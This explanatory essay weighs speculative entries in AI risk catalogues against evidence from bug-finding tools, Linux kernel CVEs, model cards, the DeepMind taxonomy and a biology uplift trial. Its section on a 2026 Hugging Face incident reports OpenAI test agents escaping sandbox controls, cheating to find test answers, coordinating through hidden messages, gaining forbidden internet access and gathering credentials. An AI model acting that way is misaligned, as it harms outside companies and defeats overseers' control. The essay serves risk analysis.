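Every taxonomy entry that engineers take seriously means more work for them, and they soon learn how often that work was needed. Regulators get less of this feedback because the companies that follow their rules do most of the checking, and legislators can endorse a warning about AI without checking it.

The closest evidence on how many needless warnings engineers will put up with comes from tools that look for bugs in software.

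### False alarms in bug-finding tools

A static analysis tool examines a program's code without running it and warns about code that seems to break a rule, such as by using memory the program has already freed. Developers then decide whether each warning is correct. An incorrect warning is called a false positive.

In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) describe what they learned from selling such a tool, Coverity, which had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. In their experience, a false-positive rate above 30% easily caused trouble. People ignored the tool, and the true bugs got lost among the false ones. The company aimed for less than 20% from its established checks, and when it had to choose, it usually preferred raising fewer false alarms to finding more bugs.

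Developers who had stopped trusting the tool dismissed complicated warnings as false, including correct ones, and then trusted it even less. The first few warnings mattered most, and if the first three or so were wrong, people tended to give up on the tool. Silly mistakes did particular damage because a tool usually had a champion inside the customer's company, and the champion usually had an enemy who would gladly tell others about the mistake.

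Wasted effort alone doesn't explain a limit as strict as 30%. If a real bug is worth four times the effort of checking a warning, as in the constructed example above, then a tool that is wrong 30% of the time still yields 2.8 times the value of the effort spent checking its warnings. Developers who abandon it must either value bugs much less than that or treat its mistakes as evidence about warnings they haven't checked. Bessey and colleagues saw both. Some customers shrugged off a serious memory error, saying that the program would crash and somebody would call.

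In *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, Sadowski and colleagues (2018) call a warning an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it, even if the fault is real. A mistaken warning that leads someone to tidy up the code doesn't count. Google allows no effective false positives in checks that can stop a program from compiling, and less than 10% in checks shown during code review. Sadowski and colleagues admit that the 10% was at first somewhat arbitrary, but they think it suits developers and matches the cutoff at other companies.

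Google enforces the limit with two buttons, "Please fix" and "Not useful". If the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks for a check rises above 10%, the team switches the check off until its author improves it. In January 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" 250 times, a ratio of about 5%. The counts leave out developers who read a warning and moved on without clicking, so they probably understate how often warnings were ignored.

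Coverity's 30% is the impression of people who sold the tool, and Google's 10% is a limit that the company's tool builders set for themselves. None of these percentages comes from an experiment that varied the false-alarm rate and measured when developers gave up. They are good evidence that developers lose patience when far fewer than half of warnings are wrong, but not that there is a precise threshold.

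Engineers also leave accurate warnings unfixed. In May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers spent a week reviewing warnings from FindBugs, a tool for Java programs. They reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 640, or 16% of those reviewed. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix. Sadowski and colleagues report that one reason engineers give for ignoring a warning is that the bug is theoretically possible but does not occur in practice. This closely resembles the complaint about speculative entries, even though the engineers were discussing code that already existed.

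Wording also affected which warnings developers rejected. About once a week, someone at Google reported that a check on a text-formatting function was wrong. The check was right every time, because the developers were using formatting codes that the function did not accept. The reports stopped when the team rewrote the message to include the code that the function does accept. An entry in a catalogue could likewise look false to engineers if it lacks a sentence explaining how the failure happens.

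### How far the comparison carries over

Like users of these tools, readers of an AI risk catalogue have limited time, need some of it to find out whether an entry matters, and can usually stop whenever they like. If half of a catalogue's entries are irrelevant to an engineer's product and the order is random, the chance that the first three are all irrelevant is one in eight. For a tool that is wrong 30% of the time, the chance that the first three warnings are all wrong is under 3%. Compilers could easily reduce the risk that readers give up early by placing checkable entries near the top.

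Engineers can't check speculative risk entries the way they check bug warnings. A bug warning points to a line in the developer's own code, but an engineer who reads that future AI systems may evade shutdown has nothing similar to inspect today. Nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate for such entries, so engineers can't learn one from experience. If they distrust the entries, they are judging each one by how plausible it sounds, and they could dismiss a real risk or accept a false one.

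Google's measure would still work on a catalogue, because it depends only on whether readers act. But it would count every entry engineers can't act on as a false alarm, even one that later proves correct. A compiler who followed this measure would end up with a list of failures that are easy to fix.

The limits also reflect how much harm a missed bug does. At Google, engineers who find a fault in a running service can release a corrected version fairly easily. Sadowski and colleagues note that the trade-offs of more complicated checks may be very different for aircraft or medical device software. A far higher rate of false alarms would be reasonable for an irreversible failure, although engineers might not tolerate it.

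Being strict about what to report has drawbacks even for ordinary software. For many years Coverity gave up on checking for errors that arise when parts of a program run at the same time. Its tool could find them fairly easily, but many users could not understand the explanations. But one of its best discoveries came from a check that nobody had seen a need for. Scott McPeak wrote it as a quick exercise to learn the system, and the company included it because there was no reason not to. The check found a flaw in the X Window System, widely used graphics software, that let any local user take full control of the computer.

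This story supports speculative entries less than it appears to. A bug-finding tool's check for an improbable bug takes up nobody's attention until it finds something, whereas every reader of a catalogue has to read or skip an improbable entry.

### The dispute over Linux kernel CVEs

People who maintain computer systems have also argued about listing flaws that nobody has shown to be dangerous. The CVE programme, which began in 1999, gives each publicly disclosed security flaw a common reference number. In February 2024 the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on devices from watches to supercomputers, took over numbering the flaws in their own code.

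Leemhuis reports in *Linux*, an article for the German technology site heise online, that administrators who for years had dealt with four to six kernel vulnerabilities a week now faced about 55. By the time he wrote, the team had issued around 3,375 CVE numbers, some of them for flaws that developers had fixed in earlier years. Weiner (2026) studied 6,464 kernel CVEs in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*.

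The Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* describes how kernel developers decide which bugs get a CVE number. Almost any kernel bug might be exploitable because the kernel sits at such a basic level of a computer, and this is often not evident when somebody fixes the bug. The team is therefore "overly cautious" and assigns a number to any bug fix that it identifies. By the standards of AI risk catalogues, many of these entries are partly speculative, because someone found and fixed a real bug but nobody has shown that an attacker could use it.

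Administrators objected first to the workload. Companies that make as few changes as possible to keep their systems stable had relied on CVE numbers to decide which fixes they needed, and now had ten times as many to review. The problem was worst in places such as hospitals, where certification rules make each update slow and expensive. Leemhuis reports that many outsiders and some kernel developers also think many of the numbers are unjustified because the fixes did not close real vulnerabilities. A reader commenting on LWN's *Why is the kernel so special?* (2024) argued that the CVE programme's rules require proof of a vulnerability before anyone assigns a number. Another replied that the kernel team was following the rules, since the fix discloses the vulnerability.

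Jericho (2024), in *The Linux CNA*, criticised what he called the team's "ID all the things" approach because it puts the initial burden of challenging an entry on everyone else. Leemhuis counted about a hundred numbers, or some 3%, that the team had withdrawn after objections. That could mean nearly all the entries were sound, or that few people had the time and knowledge to contest them.

Jones (2024), a member of the team, answered the early complaints in *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned*. He wrote that people were taking the documentation too literally, and that "any bugfix" should mean any fix relevant to security. A repair to a broken LED driver would not qualify. Three people had reviewed every change by hand, and a change got a CVE number at once only if all three voted for it. Of 16,514 changes, 863 received a number, or about 5%.

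Jones also explained why the team does not limit itself to severe flaws. People configure and use the kernel in so many ways that a flaw nobody can reach on one system may be trivial to exploit on another. Even a flaw that is minor everywhere can be one step in a longer attack. He added that the old, shorter list gave a false sense of security, because administrators who installed only the numbered fixes missed hundreds of others that mattered.

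The argument intensified again in July 2026. Schaumann (2026) noted in *432 Linux kernel CVEs* that the team had published 432 CVEs in about 31 hours, and concluded that prioritising individual kernel changes was no longer feasible. He thought that asking a language model to pick out the important ones would not help much if it chose a dozen one day and another 25 the next. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) mentioned speculation that AI-assisted bug hunting had caused the surge.

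Greg Kroah-Hartman, the team's best-known member, attributed that weekend's numbers to his catching up on reviews after six weeks of conferences and holidays, in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* (2026). But according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026), the count has risen from roughly 500 for each new version of the kernel to more than 1,500, mainly because people are using AI tools to search old code. Many of the findings are minor and some are invented. One maintainer estimated that between a third and a half of his group's 648 recent patches were low-priority fixes and clean-ups prompted by AI, and wrote that "we are completely overwhelmed".

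AI also strengthens the case for caution. Wheeler (2026), who works for the Linux Foundation but was speaking for himself, wrote in the same discussion that AI is becoming very good at turning minor bugs into vulnerabilities. If he is right, a flaw that was harmless in practice when it got its number may not stay harmless, and a list that includes only flaws with a working attack will be out of date more often.

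Kroah-Hartman recommends filtering the list automatically. Each CVE entry identifies the files that the fix changed, so a company can discard any entry whose files it does not use. He says this normally leaves about 10% of entries. At 55 entries a week, that is five or six, about as many as administrators received before 2024. Some companies already filter this way. Meissner (2026), of the Linux company SUSE, replied that SUSE had adjusted its tools and greatly increased automation to cope with the volume.

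Some entries still need review after filtering, because a company may use a file without being exposed to the flaw in it. Developers at several large companies have therefore discussed defining a few standard situations, such as a cloud provider whose customers run untrusted software, and sharing the work of judging which entries matter in each. Leemhuis warns that even this would take a huge effort. *Kernel CVEs at AWS Scale* (Johnson and Bouron, 2026), a conference talk by two engineers at Amazon's cloud business, still describes a "flood" of disclosures for organisations that maintain their own kernels.

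The dispute is only partial evidence that speculative entries damage a list's credibility. Schaumann wrote that most people he sees update only when a vulnerability attracts enough attention, so they seem to have stopped following the list. But he also wrote that this habit had more or less worked when there were only a few such events a year, so it began before the surge. Some engineers may also keep using the list because they have to. Wheeler points to the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which bars companies from selling digital products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Most AI risk catalogues have no such law behind them, so an engineer who loses patience with one can stop using it.

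AI risk taxonomies also can't use the filter unless their entries change. The filter works because a computer can match a file name against a company's own system, and an entry such as "AI could undermine human autonomy" contains nothing to match. If entries named the capability and the setting a failure requires, a company that sells a speech-recognition product could skip every entry that requires an AI system with access to a bank account. The remaining speculative entries would at least concern its own product.

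### What developers write about their own models

Developers also write their own lists of AI risks. On Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, a model usually comes with a model card that describes what the model does and where it may fail. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected all 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024 and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias or misuse.

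They found such sections in 64,116 cards, or 14%, but in 52,983 of these the developer had left the template's standard request for risk details in place. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, contained any real information about risks, and most of that was copied too. After removing duplicates, Rao and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to extract the risks, then merged similar ones by hand, leaving 2,863 distinct risks.

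Rao and colleagues then compared the developers' mentions with the risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which they used to represent researchers' views, and with 869 events in the AI Incident Database. Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44% of mentions) and about systems that are unreliable or not capable enough (37%). These categories made up 27% and 24% of the recorded incidents, respectively. The table gives the other five categories.

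| Type of risk | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Neither group's list matches the incidents well. Developers nearly overlooked malicious use, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of the incidents. Researchers gave social, economic and environmental harm more than four times its share of the incidents. Rao and colleagues regard this as foresight rather than error, because such harms develop slowly, are hard to trace and seldom make the news.

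The comparison can't show whether they are right. The incidents come from media reports, so a harm that journalists rarely cover will look overestimated on any list that includes it. The researchers' percentages reflect how many entries a subject has, not how likely anyone thinks the harm is. The developers' figures include duplicates, so a warning pasted into a thousand cards counts a thousand times. GPT-4o did the sorting, and it agreed with the Repository's classification in 83% of cases.

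AI that pursues its own goals is the category most relevant to the dispute over speculative entries. It accounts for less than 1% of developers' mentions and less than 1% of recorded incidents. The low share of mentions is weak evidence that developers are right to ignore it, because a model card describes one existing model and its author has little reason to discuss what a future system might do. Developers tend to list problems they can test, such as a model failing on texts longer than 128 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

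This fits the evidence from bug-finding tools that engineers prefer warnings they can check, but it doesn't show what they think of catalogues. Rao and colleagues did not ask the developers whether they had ever read one. A developer may have left the risk section empty because they distrusted far-fetched warnings, were short of time, or had adapted someone else's model and assumed that the original card covered the risks. The share of cards with a risk section fell from 17% in 2022 to 14% in 2024, which Rao and colleagues suspect is due to the growing number of adapted models.

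They recommend that developers use risk taxonomies as "cheatsheets" when assessing a model. They also want tools that suggest risks automatically to draw on evidence from catalogues and incident databases instead of relying on a language model alone. They did not test whether developers would use a cheatsheet, or whether they would use it less if it included failures that no one has yet seen.

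## Anticipated failures that happened and those that did not

A taxonomy can also lose credibility by leaving things out. If a company checks its product against every entry and then suffers a failure that was not listed, it has good reason to trust the taxonomy less. Compilers who delete a speculative entry to protect the taxonomy's credibility therefore risk damaging it later if that failure happens.

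A far-fetched entry can put readers off as soon as they see it, while an omission does not damage a list's credibility until the omitted failure occurs. Even then, readers can fairly blame the compilers only if the failure fell within the list's stated scope. There is little direct evidence of how much credibility lists lose through omissions, so defenders of speculative entries argue from the history of other industries and from general principles of risk management.

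### The dangers of demanding evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that policymakers who set too high a standard of evidence will systematically neglect certain risks. They accept that evidence is indispensable, but object that the evidence available at any time is a biased sample of the dangers. Open insults from a chatbot are easier to measure than subtle favouritism. Companies also choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes.

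Evidence is scarcest for failures without a precedent. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before it exploded in 1986. Those flights were weak evidence of its safety. If each launch had a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of nine safe launches in a row would still have been 91%.

Casper and colleagues' main historical cases are tobacco in about 1965 and fossil fuels in about 1985. A cancer doctor told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence", and Fred Singer wrote in 1990 that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. They print these statements beside a 2024 letter opposing California's SB 1047 and invite readers to guess which is which.

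The tobacco comparison shows that an industry can misuse a reasonable demand for evidence, but not that everyone who makes the demand is misusing it. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against a one-dimensional view of the people who call for evidence-based AI policy. Kayser-Bril used the tobacco industry to argue nearly the opposite, that AI companies avoid rules by talking about future catastrophe.

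Tobacco is also a poor parallel for a speculative entry. By 1965 doctors had already documented the harm, so the industry was disputing existing evidence. The ozone layer is a closer match. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who describe how scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and how that prediction led people to check. But that warning proved right, and a fair test would also need to include predictions that sent researchers looking for damage that wasn't there.

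Casper and colleagues think a lack of evidence can justify postponing a rule that restricts what developers do with AI. They think it is a poor reason to postpone a duty to register models or report incidents, because such duties produce the missing evidence. A catalogue entry is closer to a reporting duty than to a ban, since it prompts people to look for a problem. However, Casper and colleagues treat the downside of a registration rule as a little unnecessary paperwork. Software engineers' experience suggests that needless checks can also make people abandon the list.

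### A low bar for large dangers

In *Big bang, low bar*, Huw Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can ignore it. He compares emergency rooms, where doctors accept many false alarms because a missed heart attack can kill, with criminal courts, which demand strong proof because a false conviction is so harmful. For existential risk from AI, Price puts the heavier burden of proof on people who want to set the concern aside.

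Under his rule, if an investigation costs *C* and would prevent a share *r* of the loss *L* from a failure with probability *p*, it is worthwhile when *prL* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/(*rL*). For an investigation that costs $1 million and would prevent a tenth of the loss, the probability must exceed 10% if the failure would cost $100 million, but only 0.01% if it would cost $100 billion.

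Listing a failure may also drive readers away from the other entries. If those readers would otherwise have prevented $50 million of harm, the minimum probability that justifies listing the failure rises to ($1 million + $50 million)/(*rL*). Listing the $100 billion failure is then justified only if its probability is above 0.51%, and no probability would justify listing the $100 million one. The loss of credibility therefore counts most heavily against far-fetched entries about modest harms, although critics usually complain about the catastrophic ones.

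The standard objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that anyone who describes a large enough disaster can demand attention for it, however unlikely it is. Price calls this reasonable and says that any practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. But he thinks the objection is irrelevant to AI, where claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny".

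That reply works better for extinction as a whole than for each way it might happen. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, even the more sceptical group gave extinction from AI a 0.38% chance by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor would deny that this number measures a real probability, but forecasters had at least considered the question. A catalogue could list a thousand routes to extinction, most of which no expert has assessed. Price's rule also doesn't rank the entries that pass it, so a team that can investigate only twenty of them needs another way to choose.

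### Scoring the 2022 DeepMind taxonomy

*Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) is old enough to check its compilers' foresight against later events. It separates "observed" risks, which already had evidence in language models, from "anticipated" ones, which did not but seemed likely enough to deserve attention. Weidinger and colleagues expected more of the anticipated risks to be observed over time, but gave no dates or probabilities.

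Weidinger and colleagues say they identified 21 risks, both in their 2022 paper and in an earlier version, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). But the 2022 paper has headings for only 20, of which ten are anticipated. Their "observed" is also broader than "documented", because it includes failures that researchers had produced only in tests, such as a chatbot telling a fictitious patient to kill themselves.

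The scores use the earlier definitions of documented, demonstrated and speculative entries. A test or experiment counts only if it used a language model, and evidence counts only up to November 2026. Each score is a minimum because another source could raise it.

Criminal misuse is the clearest case of an anticipated failure that happened. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 described an extortionist who used its Claude model to help steal data from at least 17 organisations, another criminal who used Claude to develop ransomware for sale, and North Korean workers who used it to get jobs at American companies under false identities. The evidence on surveillance is weaker. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), OpenAI reported banning users who worked on a tool for monitoring protests on social media. The users claimed to send the tool's findings to the Chinese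 authorities, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

The evidence for three of the failures involving personal information or conversation comes mainly from experiments. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models could infer from people's Reddit posts where they lived and how much they earned. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) found that people revealed more about themselves to chatbots designed to elicit personal information. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) found that manipulative replies to a goodbye, such as appeals to guilt, kept people chatting for longer.

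Overreliance on a chatbot led to court sanctions in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), when a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and relied on its incorrect answer.

The economic entries had mixed results. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) found that the earnings of freelancers in the most affected occupations, such as writing, fell by about 5% on one large platform after ChatGPT appeared. But in customer service, which Weidinger and colleagues had used as an example of jobs getting worse, early evidence suggested the opposite. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that an AI assistant helped the least experienced staff most and that customers treated staff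 more politely. The International Telecommunication Union's *Facts and Figures 2024* estimated that 2.6 billion people were offline and therefore had no access to online models.

| Anticipated failure | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring sensitive information | Demonstrated | Staab and colleagues |
| Writing code for cyberattacks | Documented | Anthropic |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Documented | Anthropic |
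| Illegitimate surveillance and censorship | Speculative | OpenAI's report could not confirm use |
| Overreliance on human-like systems | Documented | *Mata v. Avianca* |
| Exploiting trust to obtain private information | Demonstrated | Zhan and colleagues |
| Nudging, deception and manipulation | Demonstrated | De Freitas and colleagues |
| Greater inequality and worse jobs | Speculative | Brynjolfsson and colleagues found some contrary evidence |
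| Undermining creative economies | Documented | Hui and colleagues |
| Unequal access to benefits | Documented | International Telecommunication Union |

Five of the ten anticipated failures are documented, three are demonstrated and two are still speculative.

### Doubtful scores and hindsight

Several of these scores depend on how strictly the scorer reads the entry. Weidinger and colleagues predicted that people would rely too much on chatbots because they seem human, but the lawyers may have mistaken ChatGPT for a search engine. The entry on creative work is about models that imitate artists' ideas, whereas many freelance writers produce routine business text. A strict scorer could move both entries to speculative, leaving three documented, three demonstrated and four speculative.

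A generous scorer could instead count both the manipulation and surveillance entries as documented. De Freitas and colleagues also found manipulative goodbyes in companion apps already on the market, and the users OpenAI banned may have been telling the truth about their surveillance tool. That would make seven entries documented, two demonstrated and one speculative. The same evidence can therefore give anywhere from three to seven documented failures, depending on the scorer.

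Some of the correct predictions also required little foresight. Weidinger and colleagues noted that almost every new technology spreads its benefits unevenly, so their entry on unequal access was almost certain to prove correct. They based their anticipated risks on experience with other language technologies, and already cited evidence for some of these risks in an overview table. They also limited their scope to the language models of the time and referred readers elsewhere for long-term dangers from more general AI. Their record is therefore encouraging for cautious extrapolation from existing systems, but provides little evidence about entries on extinction.

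Choosing this taxonomy also introduces bias. It is well known partly because later compilers found it useful, and a list from the same year that predicted mostly nonsense would probably have been forgotten. The sample is also small. Even if the ten entries were a random draw from all the predictions that careful compilers make, five hits would be compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Researchers could avoid selecting by hindsight if they scored every AI risk catalogue published in a given year, including those no longer cited.

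### GPT-2

One well-known warning that looked alarmist concerned OpenAI's language model GPT-2. In February 2019 the company announced the model but published only a small version, citing fears that people would use the full one to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Critics accused the company of stoking fear and seeking publicity. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and released the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

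Judged at the end of 2019, the warning about misuse of GPT-2 had not come true. The staged release may have prevented some misuse, but it can't explain a lack of misuse after November, when anyone could download the model. However, some misuse may have gone unnoticed, because machine-written text is hard to recognise.

By 2022 the broader concern had more support. Weidinger and colleagues listed cheaper disinformation as an observed risk, though much of their evidence came from tests and demonstrations. In one, a student made international headlines by using GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, to write convincing fake news. They also reported that GPT-2 could reveal real people's phone numbers and email addresses from its training data, even when nobody was trying to extract them. OpenAI had not included this failure in its stated reasons for caution.

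Whether the GPT-2 warning counts as correct depends on how a compiler would have worded it. "GPT-2 will cause a wave of disinformation" failed, while "language models will make disinformation cheaper" held up much better. The second wording was more likely to come true because it covered every later model and had no deadline.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), an independent review found that about 700 agents had attacked the company over six days. Earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents.

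OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the event a "warning shot" and names cheating as a primary driver. The agents were looking for answers to their test questions. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but those tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed with each other. Many agents kept going after they had an answer because they reasoned that the grader would also check how they had found it, but it did not.

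Earlier catalogues had listed the main parts of this failure:

- Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, included reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.
- Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, included the ability to break out of a restricted computing environment.
- Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, included unwanted cooperation between AI systems.

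The 2022 DeepMind taxonomy did not list such a failure. Its closest entry, on code for cyberattacks, covers people who use a model to cause harm, but no human directed this attack. The taxonomy left such dangers to other work, so the omission is consistent with its own standards. But a company that used it as a complete checklist would have been unprepared for this attack.

Reward hacking had already been demonstrated by 2026. OpenAI points to a decade-old example in which an agent playing a boat-racing game repeatedly collected the same targets instead of finishing the race. A catalogue limited to demonstrated entries could therefore have listed the cheating, but it might well have left out agents from separate tests joining forces against an outside company.

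The incident confirms that AI agents can break into a company's systems without being told to, but not that they will try to take control of society, so not every related prediction becomes a documented entry. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This resembles an old prediction that AI systems will seek resources that help with almost any goal, though it happened during a hacking test with reduced safeguards.

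Listing a failure also does little good if nobody acts on the entry. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents leaving each other messages and gaining forbidden internet access, but the people who led the security response in early July did not know how significant this was. The earlier compilers deserve credit for anticipating such failures, but their lists did not prevent the attack.

### The biology trial

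Many catalogues warn that language models could help untrained people make biological weapons. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this claim in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned about half to use leading language models and the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together model the production of a virus.

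Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance (P = 0.759). The result surprised people who had been following test scores. One of the trial's researchers wrote for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

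So few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. With groups of this size, it had a good chance of detecting an increase only if the success rate roughly tripled, from 6.6% to about 20%. The 95% interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three quarters.

People who had the models did slightly better on other measures. They were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others (P = 0.059). In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks combined, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

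Later work gives reason to expect different results from newer models. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Their chart shows that the accuracy of such advice had risen by 2026.

Models already help novices more with biology done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with language models outperformed those with only the internet. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a 2026 study of such tasks in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, but it calls the laboratory evidence mixed.

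Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller trial that compared two newer models by asking novices to write a plan but not carry it out. Reflection, which developed one of the models, concluded that neither gave material help, though the sample was small and included a significant outlier. Reflection's laboratory trials of more capable models were still at an early stage.

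Language models have been demonstrated to help novices with computer-based biology tasks, but an entry that says they enable novices to make a virus in a laboratory is still speculative. The 2025 trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect from the models of that summer, but it would be a poor reason to delete an entry about later models.

### What a record without deadlines can show

A compiler's record can look excellent or terrible depending on what one counts. Suppose two catalogues appear, and 40 serious AI failures occur in the next five years.

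| Catalogue | Entries | Entries that occurred | Share of entries that occurred | Share of the 40 failures listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 100% |
| Narrow | 50 | 25 | 50% | 62.5% |

The broad catalogue listed every failure that happened, while half of the narrow catalogue's predictions came true. An auditor who must not miss anything may prefer the broad list, but an engineer with only an afternoon to spend will get more from the narrow one.

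Even the share of entries that occurred is provisional when entries have no deadlines. Each of the broad catalogue's other 960 entries could still happen, so none can be counted as a miss, and the catalogue's score can only stay the same or rise.

A weak record can look strong when entries have no deadline and the reader counts only the hits. Suppose 60% of a careful compiler's entries come true within five years, compared with 20% of a careless compiler's, and a reader initially thinks a compiler is equally likely to be either. Each hit triples the odds that the compiler is careful (0.6/0.2), and each miss halves them (0.4/0.8). If two of ten entries come true within the five years, the odds are 3² × 0.5⁸, or about 28 to 1 that the compiler is careless. If the reader counts only the two hits, the odds are 9 to 1 that the compiler is careful.

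The same calculation gives odds of about 8 to 1 in favour of a compiler with five hits and five misses, and 243 to 1 if the reader ignores the misses. Both figures assume that the entries are independent. Those in the DeepMind taxonomy are not, because better chatbots made several of its predictions more likely at once. Its five undocumented entries are also not clear misses, but they are still relevant. A retirement rule written in 2022 would have settled how to count them.

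## Uncertainty labels on individual entries

The DeepMind taxonomy could be scored because its compilers had marked each risk as observed or anticipated. Such a mark is an uncertainty label, which indicates how strong the evidence for a single entry is or how likely the failure is. With labels, compilers can keep a far-fetched entry and warn readers about it in a word or two, which may satisfy critics of mixed catalogues. But readers may misunderstand the warning, or trust the catalogue less because of it.

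### Evidence, probability and agreement

A label can report the strength of the evidence for an entry, the probability of the failure, or how far experts agree about it. These can differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, once judged it "very unlikely" that the Atlantic's main system of overturning currents would collapse this century, and gave this judgement "high confidence". The probability was low, and the evidence for that estimate was strong. Someone who saw only "high confidence" beside the word "collapse" might think that the panel expected one. If the label said only "very unlikely", readers could not tell whether the estimate came from decades of research or from a guess.

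Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, describe the panel's rules for expressing uncertainty. IPCC authors combine their ratings of the evidence and the scientific agreement into a level of confidence. They express probability on a separate scale, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and should give an event a probability only if their confidence is high or very high. If scientists barely understand a process, IPCC authors should describe the evidence and agreement without assigning a confidence level. Under these rules, most speculative entries in an AI catalogue would have no probability, which would avoid Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to numbers that nobody can justify.

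Even experts can confuse the confidence and probability scales. Kause and colleagues surveyed scientists who were contributing to IPCC reports in 2018. They gave the same probability word a wider range when it came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence", although the IPCC's guidance assigns each word one fixed range. Earlier interviews found that some IPCC authors treat confidence and probability as interchangeable. An engineer who sees "low confidence" beside an AI failure may well take it to mean "unlikely".

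Agreement among experts can also be described in a sentence instead of a grade. The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, did this for the risk that people lose control of AI systems within several years. It said that some experts considered this implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it only modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. A policymaker can learn from this that the question is open, but not how many experts hold each view or what evidence would change their minds. Descriptions like this are also impractical for sorting a thousand entries.

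### How readers interpret probability words

Most people prefer to express uncertainty in words, but they disagree about what the words mean. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of one reader who takes "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another who takes it to mean at least 75%.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises the largest test of the panel's vocabulary. Budescu and his colleagues showed people eight sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability each one was meant to convey. They collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. One group had the panel's table for translating words into numbers, while the other saw the numbers inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The last two columns give the share of estimates that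 fell within the panel's range.

| Term | Panel's range | Separate table | Numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | above 66% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | above 90% | 19% | 37% |

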